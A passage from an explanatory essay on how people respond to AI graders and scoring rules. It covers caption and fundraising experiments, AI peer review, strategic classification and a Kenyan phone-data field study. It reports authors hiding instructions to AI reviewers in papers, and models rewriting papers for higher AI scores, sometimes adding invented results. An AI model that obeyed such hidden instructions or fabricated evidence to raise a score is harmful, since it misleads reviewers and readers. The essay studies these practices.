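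The doubling of pasting is less certain than it looks, because 26 people produced roughly three quarters of the captions with pasted text. Each of them pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions. Having about ten more of these people in one group than in the other would be enough to produce the whole difference. If chance alone assigned the 26 people to groups, a split of 18 to 8 or wider would occur about 8% of the time. The paper reports a much smaller probability of a chance result, but it seems to treat each caption as if a different person had written it.

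Another experiment makes the result more plausible. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports that workers relied on an AI's recommendations 14% less when a human-resources specialist could see whether they did. People may expect a human judge to think less of them for using AI, but not feel that embarrassment when ChatGPT is the judge.

It's debatable whether pasting was gaming. The human graders gave higher grades to captions with pasted text, so a customer who only wanted good captions would benefit. A company that pays people because it distrusts AI captions would not get what it paid for. Researchers have the same problem when participants work unsupervised, because a task that AI can do may no longer measure human effort. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, and the models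 could do most of them accurately and for almost nothing.

### Did the captions get worse?

Almog and colleagues report that, after they controlled for length, captions written for an AI judge were lower in quality than captions written for a human, whether ChatGPT or humans graded them. In ChatGPT's grades, the gap appeared even without controlling for length. People who wrote for ChatGPT scored 0.27 points lower than people who wrote for a human, with a gap for both typed and pasted captions.

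The human graders' averages point slightly the other way. Two of the three graders gave higher grades to the captions written for ChatGPT, which more often included pasted text. Among typed captions alone, or pasted captions alone, the human graders' averages did not differ clearly between the two groups. The claim that human graders also saw a drop in quality therefore depends on the adjustment for length, which works roughly like this:

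adjusted gap = actual gap − (points per character × extra characters)

Captions that were 100 characters longer scored about one point higher with human graders but only half a point higher with ChatGPT. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer, so at those rates they should have scored about 0.22 points higher with the human graders and 0.11 higher with ChatGPT. The human graders scored them only 0.10 higher, which is 0.12 less than expected, and ChatGPT scored them 0.27 lower, which is 0.38 less than expected.

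The adjusted gap shows that the captions were worth less than their length would suggest, which matters to an employer who pays by the word or whose readers are in a hurry. But it does not show that announcing an AI judge made the captions worse for human readers, because the announcement changed their length.

Suppose 250 characters is an ordinary length for people who write for ChatGPT, but only the keenest people write that much for a human. A comparison of 250-character captions then sets ordinary writers against unusually keen ones. The keen writers will probably score higher, even if the announcement made nobody's caption worse. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it makes the two groups similar as a whole but not the people within them who chose to write the same amount.

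The adjustment also assumes that the extra length itself raises the grade. Part of the link between length and grades is probably due to keen writers writing captions that are both longer and better, which is the same problem as in causal Goodhart. If adding 100 characters raises a human grader's score by less than about 0.45 points, the shortfall disappears.

Participants judged by ChatGPT spent less time on average, but the difference vanished once the researchers separated typed captions from pasted ones. Typed captions took nearly three times as long as pasted ones, and people who typed theirs for ChatGPT did not seem to rush. They may still have cared less about the result. Participants with a human judge said a high score would make them happier, regardless of the money (4.41 out of 5, against 4.09 for those judged by ChatGPT).

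### Doing less, which isn't gaming

Gaming and reduced effort can both lower quality, but they affect the score differently. In the ten-hour example, a writer who replaces real work with padding raises the score while lowering quality. A writer who stops after eight hours of real work lowers quality just as much, but scores 16 instead of 20. Penalising padding will not make the second writer work the other two hours.

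*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this. In the summer of 2025, 1,491 Americans volunteered to write a fundraising message for a food bank. The researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that an AI would evaluate the message, and told the rest that a group of people would. They also offered some volunteers a bonus for good messages, and secretly timed everyone's writing.

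Paid volunteers spent about 23 seconds less on the message, out of roughly five and a half minutes, if they expected an AI to judge them. Unpaid volunteers spent about 7 seconds less. Both differences could be due to chance. The effect was clearer among volunteers who were less committed to the cause. The researchers measured commitment by how much priority people wanted the government to give to food shortages. The less committed half wrote for 36 seconds less without pay and 40 seconds less with it, while the more committed half showed no detectable drop. Abel and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance.

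Spending less time did not reliably make the messages worse. A separate group of 1,000 people rated the messages from 0 to 100. Among the less committed volunteers, those who were unpaid wrote messages that scored 3.5 points lower with an AI evaluator, but those who were paid did no worse. Some of the drop in time may also reflect more help from chatbots, as with the captions, rather than less care.

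People may work less for an AI because they believe it can't recognise good work. Suppose a message wins $10 if the judge picks it. A panel picks a good message 80% of the time and an ordinary one 20% of the time, so improving an ordinary message is worth $6 on average. If people think the AI's chances are 60% and 40%, the same improvement seems worth only $2. A volunteer who cares about the food bank has another reason to improve the message, which would fit the difference between the two halves.

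The volunteers did rate the AI about one point lower out of ten for its ability to identify effective messages. But adjusting for this belief reduced the drop among the less committed, unpaid volunteers only from 41 seconds to 31. These volunteers also had no bonus to lose, so most of the drop must have another cause. The belief seems to explain about a quarter of the drop, but even that is uncertain because the researchers measured the belief rather than assigning it at random.

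Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, suggest that people resist AI monitoring because it makes them feel less free. In one of their experiments, 117 people recruited at a university brainstormed ideas for a theme park over a video call. Partway through, everyone got a message that they weren't coming up with enough ideas. When they worked alone on a second brainstorming task, those who thought an AI was monitoring them performed worse than those who thought a research assistant was. The supposed AI was only an account that the researchers had named "AI Technology Feed", so the label alone caused the difference.

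A working AI does not always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), 382 players of the video game Minecraft made a tool three times, and a manager rated and paid them after each attempt. Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round. An AI that followed fixed rules paid 18 cents, yet its players reported feeling about as motivated and fairly treated as those with human managers. A second, harsher AI paid 11 cents, and motivation fell.

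Dong and colleagues conclude that people take a poor rating less personally when it comes from a machine. Part of the reason may be that the milder AI's ratings rarely surprised anyone. It rated players as "intermediate" 88% of the time, and 61% of players had already described themselves that way. The harsher AI rated 47% of players as beginners. So the ratings may matter as much as whether they come from a person or an AI, and an employer can't assume that every AI grader will reduce effort.

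### Guessing wrong about the grader

The fundraising experiment gives some independent evidence that people hold the belief Goergen and colleagues found. Abel and colleagues asked volunteers what would earn a good evaluation. Of the unpaid volunteers who expected human evaluators, 38% chose emotional language and relatable anecdotes over statistics or an equal mix. The share was about 7 to 9 percentage points lower among those who expected an AI.

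People who tailor their work to what they believe an AI rewards gain only if they are right. The AI in Avery and colleagues' hiring experiment is a commercial product from an interview platform used by most of the 100 largest American companies. It scored every applicant on communication, drive, adaptability, dependability and composure, plus problem-solving for the technical jobs and relationship-building for the content creators. Only problem-solving is clearly analytical, so a content creator who played down warmth and intuition to score higher could easily have lost points. The software scored only the transcripts, so smiling at the camera would not have helped.

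Participants may also have misjudged the human graders. Almog and colleagues suspect that participants wrote shorter captions for a human because they thought a human would prefer them. But the human graders' scores rose with caption length about twice as steeply as ChatGPT's. The researchers didn't ask participants what they expected, so this explanation is untested.

Correcting people's false beliefs about what an AI evaluator values does not necessarily restore their effort. Abel and colleagues truthfully told some unpaid volunteers that the AI would look for messages that were sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable. These volunteers were about 20 percentage points more likely than other volunteers with an AI evaluator to say that emotion and anecdotes would count most. But they did not spend more time writing, and they thought no better of the AI's judgement.

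*From Opacity to Transparency* reports that explaining an AI evaluation to job interviewees brought their stress, and their efforts to manage the impression they made, closer to the levels under human evaluation. Human evaluators who could see the AI's scores relied on them and discounted their own judgement, even though the scores failed to distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones.

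## Researchers writing for AI peer reviewers

Unlike the volunteers who wrote for the food bank, who had been told who would judge their work, researchers who submit a paper to a large computer-science conference often can't be sure. In peer review, the conference sends each paper to several anonymous experts, who write reviews and give scores, and a committee then accepts or rejects the paper. Some of the experts now have a language model write the review for them.

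### How AI entered peer review

The number of papers has grown much faster than the supply of reviewers. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 6,538 papers in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. At ICLR, a similar conference, detection software classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews for 2026 as entirely AI-written. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* that 8,015 of 19,490 papers had at least one AI review alongside a human one. Detectors make mistakes, but researchers submitting to ICLR had good reason to think an AI might write one of their reviews.

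Rules restricting reviewers' use of AI have had limited effect. In 2026, ICML randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy said they had done something it prohibited. By a detector's estimate, reviewers wrote 52% of reviews without AI under the ban, compared with 37% under the looser policy. The conference accepted about 27% of papers under each policy, but this is weak evidence that AI use doesn't affect acceptance, because so many reviewers broke the rules.

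Official trials have mostly kept AI out of the decision to accept or reject a paper. In 2025 ICLR used an AI to comment on human-written reviews. It looked for vagueness, possible misunderstandings and an unprofessional tone (*What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?*, 2026). AAAI, another AI conference, went further in its 2026 edition and gave each of 22,977 papers a clearly labelled AI review, but without a score or a recommendation (*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, 2026). Each review cost less than a dollar, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a survey in which participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. So for now, an author who writes to please an AI is mostly writing for reviewers who use a chatbot without saying so.

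Researchers can upload a draft to the same chatbots, ask for a review and a score, revise the draft and ask again, as often as the deadline allows. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that scores from one free tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers' scores agree with each other. Researchers can then submit the text that the AI has already scored, whereas candidates for Pearson's English test can rehearse with practice tests but have to write a new essay in the exam.

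Conferences now also help authors test their drafts before submission. Before the ICML deadline in January 2026, Google's Paper Assistant Tool reviewed about 4,500 drafts, typically within half an hour. ICLR offers the same tool so that all authors have equal access to capable models. The tool points out errors and possible improvements but doesn't rate the paper, and reviewers never see its comments.

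### Ten rounds of review and editing

Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, tested how much such rehearsal could raise a paper's score. They used 984 papers submitted in 2024 and 2025 to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system for conferences on language technology. About a third of the papers had been rejected. Six language models, each with five different sets of instructions, scored the papers from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

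The AI scores were not much use for predicting the human ones. The best combination of model and instructions was off by 0.65 points on average, while giving every paper 2.5 would have been off by 0.68. The AI did better on correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, averaged 0.28, while human reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.26 with each other. But Hatzel and colleagues compared the AI with whichever human score was closest to its own, which favors the AI. Human reviewers also disagree so often that an AI can match their level of agreement without predicting their scores well. Baumann and colleagues call a correlation of 0.15 between AI and human scores weak, but the humans in their sample had a correlation of only 0.14 with each other.

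The simulation used Qwen3.6-35B for every step, with no help from a human author. The model reviewed the paper, proposed an edit in response, checked that the edit was of a permitted kind and matched the text, and then reviewed the new version. This cycle ran ten times. The strictest setting allowed only superficial edits, such as clarifying a sentence or reorganising a passage, while the loosest even allowed the model to invent evidence.

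| Edits allowed | Score rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the same paper reviewed again) | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Instructions adapted from Baumann and colleagues | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Anything, including invented results | 36% | 36% | 28% |

After superficial editing, 36% of the papers got a higher score. However, 27% got a higher score with no edits at all, because the model doesn't always give the same paper the same score. The edits therefore had a real but small effect, adding about 9 percentage points to the share of papers whose scores rose and taking about 6 off the share whose scores fell.

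The same randomness would mislead an author who kept whichever of ten drafts scored highest. Part of that draft's lead would be luck, which wouldn't carry over to the reviewer's own run of the model. This is another case of regressional Goodhart. The experiment also gave the author an exact copy of the grader, whereas real authors don't know which model a reviewer will use or what instructions it will get.

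Superficial editing helped papers that people had rejected more than papers they had accepted. Scores rose for 42% of rejected papers and fell for 19%, compared with 33% and 24% of accepted papers. But authors whose papers are near the borderline have the most to gain. If a conference accepts papers that score 3 or more, an extra half point would get a paper scoring 2.5 accepted but wouldn't change the decision for one scoring 1.5 or 4.

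Borderline papers may also be easier to improve by rewriting. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built software that rewrites a paper's text to score higher on an AI's marking criteria. They suggest that many borderline papers have sound results but poor explanations, which rewriting can fix, while clearly rejected papers often have deeper faults. With one language model, borderline papers gained the most, 3.33 points on the software's own scale, compared with 2.98 for clear rejects and 1.67 for clear accepts. With another model, clear rejects gained more than borderline papers, so the pattern was not consistent.

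### Why a similar experiment found a stronger effect

Baumann and colleagues gave a language model the full text of 60 ICLR papers, along with an AI's review of each, and told it to rewrite each paper to score 10 out of 10. One rewrite cost about 25 cents. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10. They call such rewriting "paper laundering", meaning cosmetic changes that raise the score without improving the science.

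Hatzel and colleagues adapted those instructions and got a tiny gain. A gain that size would arise by chance only about 1% of the time, but they had set a stricter limit of 0.1%, so they don't count it as significant.

The most important difference is probably in the instructions. Baumann and colleagues told the model to resolve every weakness, add missing content and deepen the analysis of the experiments, although it could not run new ones. They looked closely at five papers that had gained at least a point and found that most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had a new section of made-up accuracy figures and another had a new theorem with no proof. Hatzel and colleagues removed the instructions that invited such additions. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from false content.

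That can't be the whole explanation, because scores didn't rise much in the *Review Arcade* setting that allowed invented results either. However, the model rarely invented results and mostly expanded the description of the methods. Hatzel and colleagues suspect that its safety training kept it from making up evidence, or that its additions contradicted the rest of the paper.

The rewriting models differed too. Baumann and colleagues used GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and the newer one raised scores more, so using a model that writes better seems to help. Their models rewrote the whole paper at once instead of making a series of small edits. The scoring scales also make the gap look wider than it is. A rise of 0.45 on a scale from 1 to 10 is equivalent to 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is less than half of the smallest step in a *Review Arcade* score. Running the original instructions on the *Review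 Arcade* papers, with both sets of models, would show which of these differences matters.

Laundering has a drawback even when it adds nothing false. The rewritten abstracts and introductions were 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals were, on a standard measure. On average, rewriting added 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", to a paper and removed 29. It also added more emphatic words, such as "robust", than it removed. If thousands of authors did this, readers would find it harder to tell a cautious paper from a bold one.

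### What authors are known to have done

Both experiments tested edits that software made to papers. No human authors took part, and no human reviewers scored the edited versions.

In 2025, some authors hid instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which is the clearest evidence of real authors trying to game them. Most conferences forbid this and reject a paper without further review if they find any. ICML asked its reviewers to report suspicious papers and otherwise review them as normal. In February 2026 it added that it would not penalise hidden text whose only purpose was to detect whether a reviewer was using a language model. By then, ICML was also using watermarked copies of papers to check its reviewers for AI use. It flagged about 1% of reviews as breaking a ban on AI that the reviewers had agreed to, and rejected 497 papers by those reviewers.

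Rewriting a paper to suit an AI reviewer leaves no such evidence. As Baumann and colleagues point out, it breaks no conference's rules, so authors have no reason to hide it and nobody has a reason to look for it. There seems to be no count of how many authors do it.

*AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform with AI reviewers, comes closest to documenting how authors respond to AI review. Authors revised their papers after seeing the AI's comments, and the resubmitted versions generally scored higher. But only the AI scored them, so the authors may have improved their papers or just learned what the AI rewards. Some of the rise could also be due to chance, if authors who happened to get an unusually low score were more likely to resubmit.

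*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment on how authors respond to AI comments when no AI will grade the result. The researchers emailed authors AI feedback on about half of 31,020 manuscripts that had appeared online in early 2024. Within a month, authors who were sent feedback had posted 12.55% more revisions than the others. Few authors in either group revised anything, so this amounts to one extra revision for every 200 papers. Surface edits hardly differed between the groups, and the extra changes tended to be substantive, though the researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory.

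Authors with a deadline did more in response to AI feedback. After the ICML trial of Google's tool, 31% of respondents with experimental results said the feedback had prompted them to run new experiments. Of those whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said it had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, bases these figures on 869 responses, and authors who liked the tool may have been more likely to reply. Still, running new experiments is a lot of work just to please an AI, so these authors were probably trying to improve their papers. They were also preparing for reviewers who were supposed to be human, and a survey about a helpful tool is unlikely to identify authors who used it to game a score.

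### When an AI's review makes a paper better

Zhao and colleagues used software that searched for marking criteria that predicted how often other researchers would cite a paper, then rewrote papers to score higher on those criteria. The software was not allowed to change the tables of results. Three machine-learning researchers or engineers compared each of 364 revised papers with its original, without knowing which was which. In 287 cases (79%), at least two of the three preferred the revision.

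Text that a model has polished to raise an AI's score usually reads better to experts too. The superficial edits in *Review Arcade* are therefore hard to dismiss as gaming, since a clearer paragraph is an improvement even if the author only wanted an extra half point. But a reader who compares two versions may not notice that a claim no longer matches the experiment behind it, and Zhao and colleagues accept that their software may have introduced such errors.

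AI reviewers and human judges can also prefer different papers. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers scored AI-written papers higher than human-written ones on the same topics. For the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps, human judges chose the human-written paper 57% of the time and the AI-written one 33% of the time. AI reviewers do not always favor AI-written papers, however. Those on AiraXiv scored them lower than human-written ones.

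How researchers respond to an AI review depends largely on whether they can do what it asks. If the review complains that a paper lacks a comparison with a rival method, a researcher who can run the comparison can fix the problem, while one who only edits the text can explain the omission, play it down or make up a result. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, had an AI system revise 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected, over five rounds by changing the code, running new experiments and rewriting the text. It resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research had been carried out, but only 2 of 18 that concerned the idea itself, such as a lack of novelty.

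No human judged those revisions. A second AI reviewer, whose comments the system never saw, also scored the later versions higher, which makes it less likely that the system had only learned one reviewer's quirks. But AI reviewers share quirks, so a trick that works on one may well work on another. In Baumann and colleagues' sample, two AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other, far higher than either AI's scores did with the human reviewers'.

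Authors also have to know when to ignore the AI. In Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues' *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), only 65% of the ICML authors said the tool's feedback was mostly or entirely factual. It sometimes flagged correct proofs as wrong, so an author who followed every comment would damage some sound work. But it also found what one author called "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", which required changing or adding seven or eight pages to fix. Authors can confirm a bug like that for themselves, whatever score the AI gives the next draft.

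## Designing scores for people who will respond to them

Google gave ICML authors comments on their drafts but no score, so the authors had no number to try to raise. Exam boards, employers and lenders usually need a number, but they can choose the scoring rule with people's likely responses in mind. A branch of computer science studies how to do this.

### A pass mark of 60

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats scoring as a game with two moves. First the scorer publishes a rule. Then each person being scored changes the features that the rule uses, but only if doing so would leave them better off. The scorer wants verdicts that match what people deserved before they changed anything. In the paper's example, a school knows that pupils do better if their parents own many books. If it admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody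 reads.

Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60, which correctly separates candidates who know enough from those who don't. A pass is worth 10 units of effort to every candidate, and gaming takes 1 unit for each point gained. Anyone who would honestly score between 51 and 59 then benefits from gaming. A candidate at 55, for example, spends 5 units to get a pass worth 10. A candidate at 50 would break even, and anyone below 50 would spend more effort than the pass is worth.

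The examiner can respond by raising the mark to 70:

| Honest score | Pass mark of 60 | Pass mark of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Fails | Fails |
| 55 | Pays 5 and passes | Fails |
| 65 | Passes | Pays 5 and passes |
| 75 | Passes | Passes |

The higher mark screens out everyone below 60, because they would have to climb more than 10 points. The examiner gets accurate results, but candidates from 60 to 69 now have to game the test to get a pass they had already earned. (Someone at exactly 60 would only break even by doing so, so the best whole-number mark is 69.)

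The higher pass mark works only because gaming the score takes everyone the same effort. Suppose coaching halves that effort for some candidates. A coached candidate at 55 can now reach 70 with 7.5 units of effort and pass, while a candidate at 65 who refuses to game the score fails, so no single pass mark is right for both.

The best rule can also be hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the books, where each state has its own price and a change costs the difference. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no fast algorithm can always find even a locally optimal rule, meaning one that no small change would improve. These results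 concern the worst cases, and a scorer with a handful of features can often still find a good rule.

### When a rule can reward studying

In Hardt and colleagues' game, nobody can become a better candidate, so every change is gaming. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) also allows for improvement. In this model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The scorer sees only the resulting features and wants a rule that makes the valuable activities the best use of that effort.

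Their main example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Using their numbers, and assuming that every hour adds as much as the one before, an hour has these effects:

| Activity | Test | Homework | Grade if each counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | +2 | +2 | +2 |
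| Cheating on the test | +3 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Copying homework | 0 | +3 | +1.5 |

Studying raises both marks at once, so it works best when they count equally, even though it is never the fastest way to raise either one. Cheating works better than studying if the test counts for more than two thirds of the grade, and copying works better if the test counts for less than a third.

Now suppose studying adds only 1 point an hour to each mark. A student can replace an hour of study with 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying and get the same two marks with 20 minutes left over, so no choice of weights will make this student study.

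Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some weighted sum of the features will make the valuable activities people's best choice, unless people can swap those activities for others that produce equally good features with less effort. If they can, no rule that rewards higher features will work, however complicated it is. A teacher in that position has to make cheating harder or measure something else.

The writer with ten hours to spend was in that position, because 40 minutes of padding earned as many points as an hour of real work. With only that score, no bonus scheme could have made a writer who cared only about money do real work. Adding a second measure that rises with real work but not with padding, such as the number of facts a reader can confirm, would make such a scheme possible. By the same reasoning, e-rater encourages padding because so many of its features rise when a writer pads,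 not because it uses a weighted sum.

The proof assumes that the scorer knows how effort turns into features and that people work out their best response. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes part of this assumption by studying people who don't fully understand the rule. It also covers pass-or-fail decisions, where people put in only enough effort to be fairly sure of passing. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) compares rules for people who can both game the rule and improve. Cautious rules designed with gaming in mind consistently did better than rules that ignored people's responses, measured by correct acceptances minus wrong ones.

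### Does retraining settle down?

Many organisations wait for the data to change and then refit the rule, rather than trying to predict how people will respond. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated refitting stops changing the rule. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes what it was meant to predict, as when a bank charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes a default more likely.

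In a hypothetical essay grader that is refitted each year, the weight given to length can either settle or keep alternating. The more weight length gets, the more people pad their essays, and the less accurately length predicts quality. Suppose the best-fitting weight each year is 1 minus half the previous year's weight. Starting from 1, the weight goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.69, and eventually settles at two thirds. If people respond twice as strongly, the best-fitting weight is 1 minus the previous year's weight, and it alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

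Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far people's data shift when the rule changes, γ measures how sharply the average error curves upward on either side of the best-fitting rule, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change. Roughly, people must not overreact to small changes in the rule. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that this approach makes assumptions about how smoothly behaviour shifts and doesn't need an account of what people want.

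Even a rule that has settled may not be the best one. It fits the behaviour it has produced, but a different rule might have produced behaviour that was easier to judge. Perdomo and colleagues show that, under similar conditions, the settled rule is close to the best rule if people respond weakly, but people who need a visa or a job may respond strongly.

### Paying Kenyans to change how they use their phones

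Most of this research makes assumptions about how people will respond. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured their responses in a field experiment and then tested a rule built on the measurements. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, such as when they called or texted. Some Kenyan lenders use this kind of data to decide who gets a loan, and 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so the app paid people instead.

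Each week the app gave every participant a randomly assigned challenge. In some weeks it paid a flat sum, so the researchers could see how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. In others it paid for one behaviour at a random rate, for example 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers assumed that changing a behaviour gets harder the further people take it:

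cost of changing a behaviour by d = ½ × c × d²

A person who earns p for each extra action does best by adding p/c actions. If people hardly react to a payment, c must be high.

Some behaviours were much easier to change than others. Paying people an extra cent per text led them to send about 25 more texts a week, though this estimate is imprecise. Paying them an extra cent for each person they called during working hours led them to call only one more person every two weeks. People found it easier to change how much they called and texted than how often others contacted them. They also differed in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy to change a behaviour as someone at the 10th.

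In the last phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that a participant was, for instance, a high earner. The researchers randomly assigned either a standard rule, which assumed that nobody would change their behaviour, or a rule adjusted for their estimates of how hard it was to change each behaviour. They kept the rule secret from some participants and showed others the formula and a calculator. One example, in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), paid 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus 5 for every 10 calls made.

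High earners sent fewer texts, so the standard rule deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The adjusted rule deducted 0.11 cents because people can easily send fewer texts. With c at about 0.035 for texts, the formula p/c predicts that a typical person would send 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule and 3 fewer under the adjusted rule.

The researchers then compared what the app paid each person with what it should have paid, given the person's actual income or other characteristic. Across all the challenges, the typical error was:

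| | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Shown to participants | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule made its error 23% larger. Publishing the adjusted rule instead would produce an error only 9.3% larger than that of the standard rule when kept secret. Among people who saw the formula, the adjusted rule's error was 11% smaller than the standard rule's, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. For the income challenge alone, the gap was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

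This is good evidence that scorers who plan for gaming can lose less from being open about their rules. But the rules were weak. Phone use explained only about 3% of the differences in income or intelligence, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. Participants also had little time to discover easier tricks. Nobody could earn the money by improving, since making more calls doesn't raise a person's income. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an adjusted rule would lead people to do better work.

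Much of the benefit came from allowing for differences in how well people could game the score. If everyone had inflated a behaviour by the same amount, the rule could have subtracted that amount. When some people inflate it more than others, a high score can reflect either merit or skill at gaming, as it can with coaching in the pass-mark example.

An exam board could measure gaming costs in the same way, by paying some volunteers to raise one feature of their essays at a time. When ETS invited experts to fool e-rater, it learned which tricks worked but not how much effort they would take an ordinary candidate. A cheaper method is to ask people to guess. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 171 people about how Kenyans would respond to the payments, and the costs implied by their answers had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured ones. In simulations reported in the appendix, these guesses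 cut the predicted error of a published income rule from $3.88 to $3.64, while the measured costs cut it to $3.59. The guesses made no difference for the intelligence rule.

### Dropping features that are easy to game

A scorer who can't measure how hard each feature is to fake can still drop the ones that look easiest. In Kenya, this would have meant losing features such as average battery level, which was easy to change but among the most predictive. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulations, dropping such features made rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate, and in extreme cases left nothing that predicted well enough to use. Giving the features less weight worked better. An essay grader that ignored length would face the same problem in a 25-minute exam, where length predicts human scores so well.

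Dropping a feature from the score makes more sense when gaming it is itself harmful. A call centre that stops counting sympathetic phrases may lose some information about which agents are kind, but its agents no longer have a reason to recite them.

An easily changed feature occasionally deserves more weight. If the people a scorer is looking for can change the feature more easily than others can, the change helps identify them. For example, an employer who wants resourceful applicants might learn something from who figures out an awkward form.

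### Random human audits

In the ten-hour example, rarer audits needed larger penalties. The same is true of an exam with a pass mark, but the candidates just below the mark are the hardest to deter. With the mark at 60, a candidate at 55 gives up 5 by gaming to get a pass worth 10. If an examiner who can always recognise gaming checks half of the candidates and fails those who gamed, that candidate no longer gains anything by gaming. A candidate at 59 gives up only 1, so the examiner would have to check nine in ten. But if a candidate who is caught also loses 40 through a ban, checking one in five is enough to deter everybody.

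Heavy penalties make auditors' mistakes more serious. If auditors check one candidate in five and wrongly accuse 2% of the honest candidates they check, one honest candidate in 250 loses the pass and gets the ban. Agreement between auditors therefore matters as much as the number of checks. Pearson's readers often disagreed about what counted as a template.

The best experimental evidence that audits deter people is still the study of telephone solicitors, some of whom made more false claims when they saw less checking. There seems to be no recent experiment that varies how often a person checks work scored by an AI, and no published figure for the effect of Pearson's human scoring on template use.

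People can also learn how audits work. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenya paper, cites research on Chilean vendors who sold an endangered fish despite a ban. Under stricter enforcement, the vendors could learn how inspectors operated and use that to evade them. Auditing work at random gives people less of a pattern to learn.

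An organisation can also use random audits to check whether its score still tracks the target. If auditors mark 200 randomly chosen essays each month without seeing the machine's marks, a growing gap between their marks and the machine's is a warning, even if they never catch anyone gaming the score. Auditing only suspicious essays can't replace this check, because it misses gaming that looks like good work.

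### Changing the rule

Retraining takes little extra work if the organisation already collects new data, but each round begins only after people have gamed the last rule. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case chosen to show how bad this can get. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining lowered the error to about 1,500, but the next round raised it back to about 4,200, and it kept alternating between the two. Each new rule looked accurate on its training data. The rule adjusted for people's responses had an error of about 7.

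A simulation based on the Kenyan data gave less dramatic results. The retrained rule came close to the adjusted rule after about four rounds and then got worse. The decline was small for income, but the rule for predicting intelligence ended up less accurate than if it had never been retrained. An organisation that retrains on a schedule should therefore check each version against work people produced in response to it, and be willing to stop retraining if accuracy falls.

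Pearson's staff searched for new templates instead of only refitting a formula, but even they had to keep updating their detector. Frequent changes also hurt honest candidates, who may have prepared for the old rule and whose scores may no longer be comparable with last year's.

### Keeping the rule secret

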